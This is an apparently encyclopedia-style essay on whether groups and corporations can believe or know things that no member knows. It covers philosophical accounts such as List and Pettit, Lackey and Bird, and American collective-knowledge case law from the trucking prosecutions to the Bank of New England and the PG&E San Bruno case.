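None of the directors has made a mistake in logic. But if the board records the majority's answer to every question, its minutes will contradict themselves, because it will have accepted all three premises and rejected the conclusion that follows from them. To avoid this, the board could vote only on the conclusion and declare the product safe without giving reasons. Or it could vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion from them. It would then have to accept that the product is dangerous, although no director thinks so.

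Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that it can arise in any group that has to decide connected questions. In the paper's example, the workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that they can bear the loss, yet every worker votes against buying it.

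They also prove that majority voting is not the only culprit. They consider methods of combining judgments that meet three conditions:

- The method works for every possible combination of views, as long as each member's own views are complete and logically consistent.
- It treats all members equally.
- It treats all questions alike, and settles each one only by how members judged that question.

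If a group of two or more people must judge two separate claims, and also whether both are true, no method that meets these conditions can guarantee that the group's views are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.

A group can avoid this problem by giving something up. It can let one person decide, but then members no longer count equally. A board that votes only on premises gives up the third condition, because it settles the conclusion by a different method. The group can also require larger majorities and accept having no view on some questions. If there are *k* questions and each view needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members, the group's views can never contradict one another. The three directors have four questions, so each view would need the support of more than three-quarters of them, which means all three. The board would then declare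 the product not dangerous while having no view on any of the three claims that settle whether it is.

Pettit argues in *Groups with Minds of their Own* that organizations constantly face this problem because their past decisions constrain later ones. He imagines a political party that promises in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September its members vote on other spending. Even if each member's views are consistent, a majority could favor more spending there too, making the party's positions inconsistent. To be taken seriously, the party must often let its earlier judgments determine the new one, whatever most members now want.

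A group that does this has a set of views that fit together, that it revises when they conflict, and that guide what it does. Many philosophers think that is enough to have beliefs. As the three directors show, nobody can work out the group's view on a question just by asking the members about that question. Pettit concludes that such groups have minds of their own, though their beliefs are still fixed by the members' judgments and the procedures they accept. He concedes that a group cannot perceive or remember anything for itself and forms views only on matters connected with its purposes, so he calls it a person of a "bloodless, bounded and crudely robotic variety".

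Sceptics think this last step goes too far. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the argument against the force of court rulings as precedents, and finds no gap between what the group thinks and what its members think. On its reading, the voting problem is a problem in designing institutions, and shows only that people expect less consistency from a majority procedure than from a person. Others regard a company's beliefs as a useful fiction. The encyclopedia replies that people hold tobacco companies literally responsible for what they do, and can predict companies' behavior by attributing beliefs to them. Neither point settles the matter, because American law held the New York Central railroad responsible for what its traffic managers knew without requiring that the railroad itself have thoughts, and people can make good predictions using a fiction.

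### Beliefs that a company can choose

Lackey accepts that groups have beliefs but thinks Gilbert's kind of account lets groups choose their beliefs too easily. She gives a slightly fictionalized version of a real case. All the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris believe the evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because so much money is at stake, they jointly accept, as the company's official position, that smoking is neither addictive nor harmful. The company then prints this in its advertisements and defends it against critics. If joint acceptance is enough for group belief, Philip Morris believes its advertisements and is not lying, which Lackey finds absurd. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, explains that the objection extends to accounts based on voting, like Pettit's, since directors can vote strategically too.

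Gilbert's defenders could answer that the directors had made two commitments. They discussed the evidence and agreed to hide it, so among themselves they had already treated smoking as dangerous. Their later agreement was only about what to tell the public. This answer works if the directors spoke openly to one another, but not if each kept quiet about the evidence and voted for the convenient answer.

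List's definition of corporate belief suggests another reply, which is to infer a company's beliefs from everything it does and not only from what its board has declared. If Philip Morris buried its own research and set money aside for lawsuits over lung cancer, it was acting on the belief that smoking causes cancer, whatever its board had declared. A company that believed its advertisements would have had no reason to do either. This reply helps less when a company really does plan everything around its official position.

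Lackey's own account makes a group's belief depend on its members' beliefs. Ball quotes her definition in *Critical Notice*. It requires that a significant percentage of the group's operative members believe the claim, and that their reasons, added together, not be seriously incoherent. Two directors who think a coating is dangerous, one because it contains an additive and the other because it doesn't, would fail the second condition. Philip Morris meets neither condition for believing its advertisements, so it lied. But the definition also implies that the board bound by its premises doesn't believe the product is dangerous, even if it orders a recall, because no director in the table believes it.

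Lackey's account can also let a company escape the charge of lying. Hyska imagines a drug company whose directors know from confidential tests that its opioid pill is unsafe if someone crushes the coating. When a journalist asks about this, the company's spokesperson, who has never seen the tests, guesses that the company thinks the pill is safe and says so. The company has said something that it does not believe. For Lackey, however, a lie also requires an intention to deceive, and neither the spokesperson nor the directors had one, because the directors didn't know that she was going to speak. Hyska then adds an executive who kept the spokesperson ignorant so that this would happen. On several leading theories of group intention, the company still has not lied. The executive acted much like the one in Diamantis's pipeline example who shut down a channel between departments.

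### A hazard that nobody considered

None of these accounts implies that the coatings firm believed its product was dangerous. On Lackey's and Quinton's accounts, the firm lacked that belief because nobody there held it. Gilbert's account does not require any member to believe the claim, but it requires the members to commit themselves to it, and A, B and C never discussed the danger. Even if the staff had agreed to believe whatever the safety officer said, that agreement would have committed them to the claim only if the officer had stated it.

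List and Pettit's account comes closer, because a board can reach a conclusion that every director rejects. But the directors in the table considered the question and voted on each premise, whereas the facts known to A, B and C never reached a board. Pettit does say that a group can "register and endorse" facts that its members perceive, and someone might argue that the firm did this through its ordinary paperwork, since A signed purchase orders in the firm's name, B filed sales reports and C kept laboratory records. Perhaps the firm thereby accepted all three premises.

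Even so, the coatings firm had not drawn the conclusion. Pettit's standard of rationality requires an agent that accepts the premises either to accept what follows or to give up a premise. An agent that does neither can be criticized for lacking a belief it ought to have. In a group that votes on premises, someone such as the chair announces the result. The coatings firm had no procedure for comparing a purchase order with a laboratory record, and nobody had asked whether the product was safe to heat.

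List points out that a state can act on intelligence that most of its citizens have never heard of, but in that case analysts have formed a view and passed it to people who can act on it. The coatings firm did nothing that reflected the danger. It kept selling the product and handing out a leaflet that described it as harmless in normal use. If the board had approved that leaflet as the firm's position, Gilbert's account would imply that the firm believed there was no hazard.

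## Whether a group can know what no member knows

If a group can know only what it believes, the coatings firm did not know that its product was dangerous. Some philosophers instead start from the purpose of knowledge, which is to give someone reliable information to act on, and ask whether a group has a way to get and use such information. On this approach, a group might know something that no member knows or even believes.

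### Fixing a ship's position

The standard example comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation aboard the USS *Palau*, a U.S. Navy assault ship, for his book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Near land, sailors on each side of the ship measure the directions of landmarks and report them by telephone. Another sailor writes the figures down, and another draws them as lines on a chart, which cross at the ship's position. Philosophers who use the example usually add that the crew as a whole knows the ship's position although no single sailor does.

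That addition probably doesn't describe ordinary chartwork, since the sailor who draws the lines can see where they cross. It would be true if a computer took in the figures and steered the ship. Either way, the example shows that people and instruments can complete a calculation together that none of them carries out alone.

Calling the result the crew's knowledge also assumes that anything that behaves in a well-informed way knows something. A thermostat responds to accurate information too, but hardly anyone would blame it on the grounds that it knew something. The philosopher of science Ronald Giere accepted that a crew and its instruments share the cognitive work, but he attributed knowledge only to the people. LSE's *Who Knows?* counters that people hold groups, unlike computers, to account for not acting on what they know. As with the tobacco companies, that practice does not settle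 whether the group itself knows.

The ship also has something that the coatings firm lacks. Its crew has a procedure that brings the separate measurements together every few minutes.

### Bird's social knowers

The philosopher Alexander Bird tried to say in general terms what such a group needs. In a 2010 article on scientific knowledge, he gave three conditions for a social knower:

- It regularly produces statements, such as reports or articles.
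- It has mechanisms whose function is to make those statements more likely to be true.
- The statements feed into the group's actions or its further inquiries.

Bird's main example is the scientific community, which publishes papers, checks them by peer review, and uses them in later research and public policy. He imagines a Dr N, who publishes a discovery in a little-read field. Years later, Dr N has died, and everyone else who read the paper has died or forgotten it. Then a Professor O finds it through an index and makes it famous. Bird thinks science knew the result all along, because anyone who needed it could have looked it up. He thinks a reclusive Dr Q, who left a discovery in a drawer, added nothing to what science knew.

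Carter's *Group Knowledge and Epistemic Defeat* separates two claims that such examples can support. The moderate claim is that a group can know something that no member knows. Carter imagines three experts who use strict scientific methods to date a pot to about 14,000 BC and report this as their committee's finding. All three are creationists who privately believe that the earth is less than 6,000 years old. If the committee knows the pot's age, it knows something that none of its members believes, though all three are well aware of the finding. The radical claim is that a group can know something that every member is completely unaware of, such as Dr N's forgotten result.

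Anyone who says the coatings firm knew of the danger needs the radical claim, because the thought had never occurred to A, B or C. They do belong to the right sort of group. Bird borrows from the sociologist Émile Durkheim the idea that dividing up work binds people into a whole by making them depend on one another, and this describes a company's staff better than it describes the world's scientists. Bird develops the approach further in *Naturalized knowledge‐first and the epistemology of groups*, which defends an account of group knowledge based on its function and contrasts it with Lackey's.

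### Lackey's objections

Lackey, who thinks that a company's beliefs depend on those of its members, rejects the radical claim that a group can know a fact no member is aware of. Her main argument combines two principles. One is that if someone knows a thing, it is reasonable for them to act as if it is true. The other is that a group does something only if at least one member does something that contributes to it. She argues that when no member is aware of a fact, the group can still act only through its members, and if their actions suit the fact, that is luck. It is therefore not reasonable for the group to act as if the fact is true, so the group does not know it.

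She illustrates this with a case adapted from Tollefsen. The 47 members of a United Nations population commission work separately and enter their data into a computer. The computer works out that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and sends this result directly to the *New York Times*, which reports it as the commission's finding. No member is aware of it. Lackey doubts that the commission has done anything, any more than an elevator does something when its doors open. The result would also have no connection with how the members voted on more funding for programs for Latinos. They would vote no, because they would have no reason to think that the population was growing.

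Her other objection is that accounts like Bird's leave no room for saying that a group should have known something. If someone receives an envelope and has good reason to open it but doesn't, they can be at fault for remaining ignorant. If information within reach already counted as known, there would be no ignorance to criticize. Her example of such a group closely resembles the coatings firm. One Chicago police officer knows that a seven-year-old, Jimmy Smith, is missing. A second lives next door to him and saw him leave home in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt. A third has seen a boy of that age in such a T-shirt walking through a park with a man. Nobody has connected these facts, and it seems wrong to say that the police know where Jimmy probably is.

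Lackey's alternative, which follows her account of group belief, is that a group has a justified belief only if some of its operative members have it too, for reasons that fit together. In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, she shows why the reasons matter by imagining 99 prison guards who know that only Alan, Bart or Chris could be planning an escape. A third of them have good reason to suspect Alan alone, a third Bart and a third Chris. All 99 conclude that someone is planning an escape, but for each prisoner, 66 guards think it isn't him. If the group believed whatever most guards believed, it would believe both that someone is planning an escape and that nobody is.

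### Acting on information that nobody has read

The argument about action is weaker than it seems. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, point out that individuals also fail to act on what they know, for instance when a question catches them off guard. Knowing something makes it reasonable to act on it only when the circumstances are suitable, and for many groups a vote by uninformed members is not a suitable circumstance. For example, polling the sailors would be a poor way to test whether the *Palau*'s crew knew the ship's position.

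They then change the UN case so that the data do affect the vote. Before collecting any figures, the commission resolves to vote for more funding if the birth rate is rising and against it if the rate is falling. The computer determines which has happened, and an intern who has not seen the data presses the corresponding button. The commission now responds sensibly to the rise in the birth rate, though none of its members is aware of the rise.

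In *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, Povich reaches a similar result by distinguishing acting on knowledge, where the knowledge helps cause the action, from merely acting in accordance with it, where the two agree by chance. Only acting on knowledge is reasonable, for a person or a group. Povich imagines software that searches old scientific papers for statistically sound results, finds one by Dr N, and passes it to another program, which recommends developing a drug. A scientist clicks "approve" without having heard of Dr N. Because the forgotten paper contributed to the decision, the decision did not agree with the community's knowledge merely by luck.

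These examples show that information no member has read can guide a group's behavior, but not that such information is knowledge. A family might install an alarm that calls the police while everyone is asleep. They have arranged a sensible response to burglars, and it works as planned, but it would be odd to say they knew a burglar was in the house. Hiller and Randall think the simplest explanation of the commission's vote is that it knew about the birth rate, but it is equally simple to say that its members made a plan and a machine carried it out.

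Much of the disagreement is about whether a company's files are more like a person's memory or like unopened mail. Lackey compares Dr N's paper to an unopened letter on someone's desk, in which a friend confesses to a crime. The recipient could learn of the crime but doesn't yet know of it. Povich replies that this comparison assumes what Lackey has to prove. People know many things they are not thinking about, and he regards the paper as a memory that the scientific community has not recently recalled.

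Memories can also conflict with current beliefs. Lackey supposes that most scientists come to believe the opposite of Dr N's result and approve drugs on that basis. She says that if their belief destroys the community's knowledge, it is arbitrary that members' minds can destroy knowledge they aren't needed to create. If it doesn't, the community knows one thing while believing the opposite. Povich suggests that the published result undermines the scientists' belief instead, because the community could have checked its own literature. Carter argues that the moderate claim has trouble with such conflicts too, at least if group belief is understood as a joint commitment. A company could face the same conflict if its computer flagged a hazard while its board approved a leaflet denying it. An advantage of Povich's answer in that case is that a firm could not get rid of knowledge by announcing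 the opposite.

### A structure that works

Hiller and Randall agree with Lackey that the police department did not know where the missing boy was, although officers could have worked it out by talking to one another. They therefore give up Bird's suggestion that a group knows whatever its members can get access to, and note that Bird himself backed away from it later in the same article. They hold that a group knows something only if it has a properly working structure for gathering or combining that kind of information.

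Hiller and Randall show the difference by adding a computer to the police case. Every officer must now file reports with a central system, which switches on a light and prints the result when it has enough information about a missing child. When it does this for Jimmy Smith, a clerk picks up the printout without looking at it and hands it to the mayor. They say that the department knew where the boy probably was, and that people could rightly blame it for not acting. In another version, the computer has broken down and nobody has noticed. The officers have exactly the same thoughts as before, but the department no longer knows. If this is right, what a group knows depends partly on its equipment.

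A group's purpose determines what counts as a working structure. Scientists publish so that later researchers can search the literature, so Hiller and Randall agree with Bird that science can know some results that everyone has forgotten. But if a police department consults its old files only occasionally, it does not know about a forgotten clue in one of them. Two groups with the same members can also know different things. If a chess club and a basketball team have identical members, only the club knows chess openings, because only the club has an arrangement for learning and discussing them.

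This approach risks giving groups too much knowledge. The philosopher Jesper Kallestrup, one of its critics, imagined a society that exists to collect information from Wikipedia. The society has a suitable, working structure, so it would seem to know everything in the encyclopedia. Hiller and Randall (2023), in *Group Dispositional Belief, Information Possession, and "Epistemic Explosion"*, respond by also requiring the group to possess the information. The information must be in the group's archives, devices or members' memories, or follow from what is there in a way that is easily apparent to the group. The society would therefore know Wikipedia's contents if it had downloaded them, but not if it only looked pages up online.

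Hiller and Randall admit that this fits badly with their view that knowledge depends on how a group functions, since the two societies can answer questions equally well. They suggest that a computer belongs to a group if the group owns it or keeps it on its premises. By that test, a coatings firm that moved its laboratory records to a rented server might no longer know what was in them, though its chemists could read them as easily as before. Hiller and Randall also try to avoid the problem by treating the society as part of a larger group of Wikipedia's contributors and readers, which does possess the information.

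One reply to the objection that the group has no belief is that groups can know things without believing them. *Pluralism About Group Knowledge* (Hiller and Randall, 2023) considers this reply and compares knowledge to a mousetrap. The typical mousetrap has a spring, but a device that catches mice in some other way is still a mousetrap. Similarly, perhaps human knowledge requires belief, while a group needs only stored information that it can use. This makes group knowledge possible but less like human knowledge. Under a criminal statute that requires knowledge, for example, the question is whether the defendant was aware of a fact, and a corporation is not obviously aware of what is in a printout that nobody has read.

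### Knowledge that stays with people

In *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, Kallestrup (2022) accepts that a group can know what no member knows, but argues that such knowledge always depends on the members' mental states, reasoning and working relationships. On this view, a machine cannot supply what the members lack, and two groups alike in all those respects know the same things, whatever their libraries and computers contain.

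Kallestrup's clearest example is a criminal trial for careless driving. The admissible evidence proves beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was driving the van that hit the victim. The jurors have also heard, from a source that is usually reliable but wrong this time, that the defendant was at home. This hearsay prevents each juror from knowing that the defendant is guilty. But the judge has told them to ignore it, so Kallestrup thinks the jury as a body does know this, though a jury of the same people would not know it in a civil court that admitted the hearsay.

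Lackey objects that courts exclude hearsay mainly for fairness, because the other side can't cross-examine its source, and that such a rule doesn't make a verdict better supported by the evidence. Kallestrup replies that a jury exists as a knower only under the rules of the court. Even if this reply works for juries, extending it to companies is dangerous because they write many of their own rules. A firm could tell its safety committee to ignore customer complaints and then claim to know that its product was safe. Kallestrup says a group's standards must fit with the rest of society, which would rule out the crudest manipulation but perhaps not a plausible-looking policy on which complaints to count.

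Kallestrup also uses one of Bird's examples, in which a physicist and a mathematician divide a proof between them. The physicist must show that *p* is true, and the mathematician that *p* implies *q*. They don't talk to each other while they work. An assistant will publish a prewritten paper announcing *q* if both results arrive. When they do, Kallestrup says, the team knows *q*, although neither scientist knows yet that the proof is complete. They planned the work together, and each acted on what they knew by sending in a result. He considers the library where the paper ends up irrelevant, so he denies that science still knew Dr N's discovery once everyone had forgotten it. If it did, burning down the library would destroy the knowledge without changing anyone's mental state.

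What the assistant understands matters a good deal. Kallestrup says that the assistant deliberately draws the conclusion from the two results. An assistant who understands the results when drawing it would seem to know *q*, in which case somebody involved does know it. If the assistant merely checks that two envelopes have arrived, a computer could do the job just as well, and it is hard to see why the team should know *q* only if a person does it.

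Hiller and Randall use a similar case to argue for the opposite view. A thousand people want to know the first million digits of pi as a group, so each memorizes a different run of a thousand digits. A sheet of paper lists their names in the order of their digits. Hiller and Randall say that if the sheet burns, the group no longer knows the million digits, even if nobody has noticed the fire. Kallestrup would take this as a reason to deny that the sheet was ever part of the knowledge.

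### The coatings firm with and without a system

These philosophers' accounts can be applied to the coatings company, though none of them discusses such a case. In the original example, nothing connects A's purchase records, B's sales reports and C's laboratory notes. Suppose instead that a computer compares all three and sends a warning to the safety office when it finds a dangerous combination. The office normally stops shipments the same day. This time the computer sends a correct warning while the office is empty for a holiday, and the coating ships before anyone reads it.

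| Account | Nothing connects the records | The warning arrives but nobody reads it | The safety officer reads the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lackey | Does not know | Does not know | Knows, if the officer has authority over product safety |
| Kallestrup | Does not know | Probably does not know | Knows |
| Bird and Povich | Does not know | Knows | Knows |
| Hiller and Randall | Does not know | Knows | Knows |

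The accounts disagree only about the unread warning. On Lackey's account, the warning is like an unopened envelope, and the firm may be at fault for leaving the office empty. Kallestrup would probably object that no person combined the reports. The warning meets Bird's conditions because the firm produced it by a method designed to get it right, for an office that acts on such warnings. Hiller and Randall would add that the system was doing the job the firm built it to do.

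Without the system, Bird's account does not clearly give the firm knowledge, even though anyone there could have found the three facts by asking. Lackey reads him as committed to attributing knowledge on that basis in the police case. But Dr N had at least published his conclusion, while the coatings firm had never produced any statement that its product was dangerous. The condition about possession that Hiller and Randall added does not help either. The danger follows easily from facts in employees' memories, but it was not easily apparent to the firm, which would still need a working structure for combining such facts.

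The philosopher Søren Harnow Klausen has proposed a more liberal account, which requires very little of a group's formal organization or its members' states of mind. Its guiding principle is that groups should meet the same standard as individuals. This makes it easier to credit the firm with knowledge when the system works, but helps little when nothing connects the records. Hiller and Randall note that even one person who has learned three facts does not know what follows from them until they draw the conclusion. People do sometimes count as knowing an obvious consequence they have never considered, and a manager with all three facts in mind might be one of them. But A, B and C are more like three strangers who each know one fact that means little without the other two.

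Even the philosophers most willing to credit groups with knowledge hold that what members know separately becomes the firm's knowledge only when something in the firm combines it. The collective knowledge doctrine, taken literally, requires less than any of them do. The need for combination also affects when the firm knew. If the computer compared records every Friday and a customer died on a Wednesday, the firm would have had all three facts at the time of the death, but Hiller and Randall would say it did not know of the hazard until that Friday.

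## American courts that add employees' knowledge together

The collective knowledge doctrine began with prosecutions of trucking companies. Federal rules limited driving hours and required every driver to keep a daily log of time spent driving, doing other work and sleeping. Companies had to collect the logs and report to the government each month any drivers who had exceeded the limit.

Drivers at Inland Freight Lines, which ran trucks out of Salt Lake City, filed both logs and trip reports, and the company used the trip reports to work out their pay. According to the Tenth Circuit's *Inland Freight Lines v. United States* (1953), the logs differed widely from the trip reports, and the drivers' testimony indicated that the logs were false. One person in the office knew what was in the logs and another knew what was in the trip reports, but nobody had compared them. In an earlier appeal in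 the same case, *Inland Freight Lines v. United States* (1951), Judge Bratton attributed both people's knowledge to the company.

The company still won that first appeal, but only because the trial judge had told the jury that negligence, or a failure to check certain documents, could count as knowingly and willfully breaking the law. The appeals court ordered a new trial, and a second jury convicted on three counts instead of five. The distinction between negligence and a knowing violation was a fine one in this case, since much of what the company did wrong was failing to compare its own documents.

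Later courts followed the 1951 opinion. Drivers for Sawyer Transport in Minnesota wrote in their logs that they were off duty, or in another place, at times when officials, mostly in Wisconsin, were citing them for offenses such as carrying overweight loads. The company knew about the citations and had several times posted bail or paid the fine, but different employees handled the fines and the logs. In *United States v. Sawyer Transport, Inc.* (1971), Judge Neville accepted that mere negligence might not be enough for a conviction, but held that the company's own records gave it actual knowledge that the logs were false. Sawyer complained that policing about 9,000 logs a month cost too much. Neville replied that Congress had placed that burden on trucking companies, and noted that a government inspector had warned Sawyer's president about false logs in 1967. The fines totaled $1,600, according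 to the appeal decision, *United States v. Sawyer Transport Inc.* (1972).

In another case that Neville relied on, *Riss Company v. United States* (1958), the carrier trained its drivers and sent out its own safety patrols. Nobody at the company admitted noticing the drivers' illegal hours, though an expert could have seen them at a glance. The appeals court held that the company had the means to detect the violations and was not excused by its failure to do so. The logs themselves showed the excess hours, so the company was at fault because nobody had looked properly, and there were no separate pieces of knowledge to combine.

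### A sick driver

The doctrine's most quoted statement comes from a dispute over sick leave. T.I.M.E.-D.C., a national trucking company, had a problem with absences at its terminal in Winchester, Virginia. In late summer 1972, it began sending any driver who called in sick a letter recording the absence as unexcused. A doctor's note would cancel the letter, but the company explained this only by word of mouth, and drivers disputed whether the dispatcher had told them.

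On 21 October the wife of Carlton Brown, a driver, called to say he had an ear infection. The dispatcher said a letter would go in Brown's file. About three hours later Brown called back and asked to work. He drove 110 miles toward Knoxville, vomited and could not go on. The previous month another driver, Loring Nail, had done much the same with an injured back, saying he had too many years of service to receive another letter.

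A federal regulation prohibited companies from letting a driver work while too ill to drive safely. In *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C., Inc.* (1974), Judge Dalton found the company guilty over one driver, Brown, but not over another, Nail, and imposed a $100 penalty. By October the drivers' union had filed a grievance about the letters, so the company had been warned that these worried drivers. The grievance and what the dispatcher had heard on the telephone together gave the company reason to doubt that Brown's change of mind meant he was well. Dalton held that a company cannot plead innocence on the ground that the information was spread among several employees, none of whom had all of it.

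The dispatcher already knew that Brown had been ill, and several drivers had asked him what the letters meant. One employee therefore already had some of the information, and the grievance supplied the rest, which makes the facts less extreme than Dalton's statement of the rule.

In all these cases the company already had a duty to find out the fact. The regulations required carriers to collect logs so that someone could check drivers' hours, and prohibited carriers from sending out sick drivers. The companies knew about these rules. A carrier that gave the logs to one clerk and the fines to another had divided a job the law required it to do as a whole. The trucking cases are a weaker precedent for saying the coatings firm knew of the gas, unless some regulation required the firm to find out how its product behaved when hot.

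Dalton also applied a broad definition of "willfully". For offenses that are wrong only because a regulation prohibits them, the government had to prove only that the company had intentionally disregarded the rule or been plainly indifferent to it, not that it had an evil purpose.

### The Bank of New England

The doctrine became widely known through a banking case. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough, a regular customer at the Prudential Branch of the Bank of New England, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions. Each time he gave a teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and the teller handed him the whole sum at once. Banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. The Bank of New England reported none of McDonough's withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after receiving a grand jury subpoena.

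Prosecutors charged the bank, McDonough and two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy. Only the bank was found guilty. On appeal, it argued that several small checks did not make one large transaction. In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), Judge Bownes disagreed because the regulation concerned the cash that changed hands, not the number of checks.

The harder question was whether the bank had acted willfully, which required both knowledge of the reporting rule and a specific intent to break the law. The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find each.

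| What the government had to prove | Through one employee | Through the bank as an institution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the rule | An employee knew, through the job, that withdrawals using several checks could require a report | Several employees each knew part of the rule, and the parts added up to the whole |
| Willfulness | An employee willfully failed to do what was needed to file a report | The failure to file resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference" |

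In the judge's illustration, employee A knows one facet of the reporting requirement, B knows another and C a third, and "the bank knows them all". These employees are like those at the coatings firm, except that they know parts of a legal rule rather than facts about a hazard. The instruction counts what logicians call distributed knowledge as the bank's own knowledge.

But under these instructions, the jury could not convict the bank on its employees' combined knowledge alone. It also had to find that an employee had acted willfully or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent. The judge told jurors that, in deciding whether the bank had been indifferent, they should consider what it had done to teach employees the law and check that they followed it, how it had responded to information it received, and whether it had carried out its own policies.

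The bank objected that the knowledge instruction allowed the jury to convict it for negligently maintaining a poor communications network. It argued that a company does not know something if one part of the company has half of the information and another part has the other half.

Bownes called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" because the bank, like all large companies, had divided its operations into small components. He wrote that a company's knowledge of an operation is the total of what the employees handling each component know, whether or not those employees know what the others are doing.

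This explains why courts might want such a rule, but it doesn't really answer the objection. Dividing up work explains why different employees held the two halves of the information, but the bank's point was that nobody had put them together. Diamantis similarly criticizes the doctrine for treating scattered information as knowledge. Bownes gave a better answer, the requirement of willfulness. He noted that the instructions, taken as a whole, told jurors not to convict for accidents or mistakes, and that the Supreme Court had accepted indifference to a regulatory statute as a form of willfulness. Jurors following those instructions should have acquitted a bank that merely had poor internal communications.

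### What the head tellers knew

The evidence at trial showed that Orlandella and Murphy each knew both how McDonough withdrew his money and that the bank required reports, so it did not rest only on adding together what different employees knew. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that she knew the withdrawals were reportable because Murphy had told her. She also testified that Murphy had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

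Other staff suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker who was arranging his withdrawals to avoid the reports. In May 1983 a project coordinator had sent branch managers and head tellers a memo saying that transactions adding up to more than $10,000 in a day were reportable, and an auditor had discussed the subject with both head tellers. On 7 August 1984 the branch manager and head teller learned that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had time to report the last one, from 31 July, but didn't.

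If Wong was telling the truth, Murphy had both the knowledge and the intent, and respondeat superior attributed both to the bank. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, conclude that the court seemingly relied on this ordinary rule despite its discussion of collective knowledge. They are right that the conviction could have stood without adding employees' knowledge together. But Bownes also wrote that the jury could have found flagrant indifference in bank personnel's failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable.

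The jury's reasoning is less clear. It acquitted Murphy and Orlandella of helping the bank break the law, which is odd if it convicted the bank because of what Murphy had done. Some jurors may have relied on the bank's indifference as an institution, or they may have been reluctant to punish two tellers. The appeals court did not have to settle this, because it was deciding only whether the instructions were correct and the evidence sufficient. The case is therefore good authority for giving a jury the A, B and C instruction, but it does not show that a company is guilty when nobody inside it knew enough to see the problem.

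### Notice in civil law

Pooling employees' knowledge is less controversial in civil law, where nobody has to prove a guilty mind. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, sets out the usual rule in section 5.03. In dealings between a company and an outsider, the company has notice of a fact that one of its agents knows or has reason to know if the fact is material to the agent's duties. The rule does not apply if the agent is acting against the company's interests or owes someone else a duty to keep the fact secret.

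The official commentary adds that a company cannot avoid the rule by being large or divided into departments, and it treats an organization as having the collective knowledge of its agents. An agent's knowledge counts even if the agent learned the fact outside work. This makes the civil rule broader than the instruction in the bank case, which covered only what employees knew within the scope of their jobs.

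A person can have notice of a fact without knowing it. Under the Restatement, people have notice of a fact if they know it, have reason to know it, or should know it to fulfill a duty to someone else. A court can therefore attribute to the coatings firm the facts that A, B and C know, and then ask whether a reasonable company that knew them all would have realized that customers were in danger. In a negligence suit, the firm could not defend itself simply by showing that its buyer had never spoken to its chemist.

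The requirement that the fact be material to the agent's duties could still exclude one of the facts. C's knowledge of the gas is plainly relevant to a chemist's work, but if B only takes orders, the firm might argue that the temperature of customers' ovens is irrelevant to B's job. Without B's fact, nothing shows that anyone heats the coating.

The Restatement also does not pool agents' knowledge to prove dishonesty. Under its commentary, a company may not be liable for fraud if one agent makes a false statement in good faith while another knows the facts that make it false. The company has notice of those facts, but the agent who made the statement did not intend to deceive anyone.

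### Collective knowledge and collective intent

Criminal courts have mostly drawn the same line between collective knowledge and collective intent. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the coatings firm knew the facts that made its safety leaflet false. Under a doctrine of collective intent, the firm would also have meant to deceive its customers, even though no employee did.

Crudo and Schalkwyk (2017), in *Prosecuting the Corporate Mind*, distinguish knowledge from intent by saying that sufficient knowledge is mainly a matter of quantity and sufficient intent a matter of quality. Facts held by separate employees can together show a danger, but combining innocent purposes does not produce a guilty one.

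The case usually cited is *United States v. LBS Bank-New York* (1990), in which the government accused a bank of joining a conspiracy to defraud the government. The judge accepted in a footnote that a company has the collective knowledge of its employees, but said that specific intent could not be aggregated in the same way (Crudo and Schalkwyk; Nyquist and colleagues). The jury needed evidence that at least one of the bank's agents had intended to join the conspiracy. Courts in fraud and manslaughter cases have also refused to find a company guilty by combining the innocent acts or mental states of separate employees.

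Knowledge is harder to separate from mental state when the crime requires less than a specific intent. Crudo and Schalkwyk describe a 1997 case in which New Hampshire's highest court upheld the conviction of a college fraternity over underage drinking. Members were aware of the facts, so the court attributed their knowledge to the fraternity and found that it had recklessly disregarded the risk. The decision cited *T.I.M.E.-D.C.*, where indifference to a safety rule had been enough to establish the mental state. In cases like these, evidence that a company knew the facts and did nothing is also most of the evidence needed to prove its mental state.

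### The San Bruno pipeline

A prosecution in California tested how far this reasoning could go. On 9 September 2010, a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) ruptured in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The resulting fire killed eight people, injured 58 and damaged 108 homes, 38 of them beyond repair, according to Judge Henderson's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Failure to State an Offense*.

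PG&E's records described the 30-inch pipe at that spot as seamless. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the explosion, found that the pipe had a welded seam along its length and had broken at a defective weld. Anyone using the records to plan inspections would have had no reason to look for a bad seam there. This differs from the coatings firm, where each employee's information was correct. If a pipe's record is wrong, combining it with correct information can make a dangerous pipe look safe.

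Henderson told the jury that the prosecution did not depend on proving what had caused the explosion, NBC Bay Area reported. The *Indictment* (2014) accused PG&E of breaking federal rules on keeping records, identifying threats to its pipelines and giving the most threatened lines priority. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California wrote in *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding* that the trial evidence showed the company knew its records were inaccurate or incomplete and willfully failed to correct them. It had also failed to treat some pipelines as high risk after letting their pressure rise too far.

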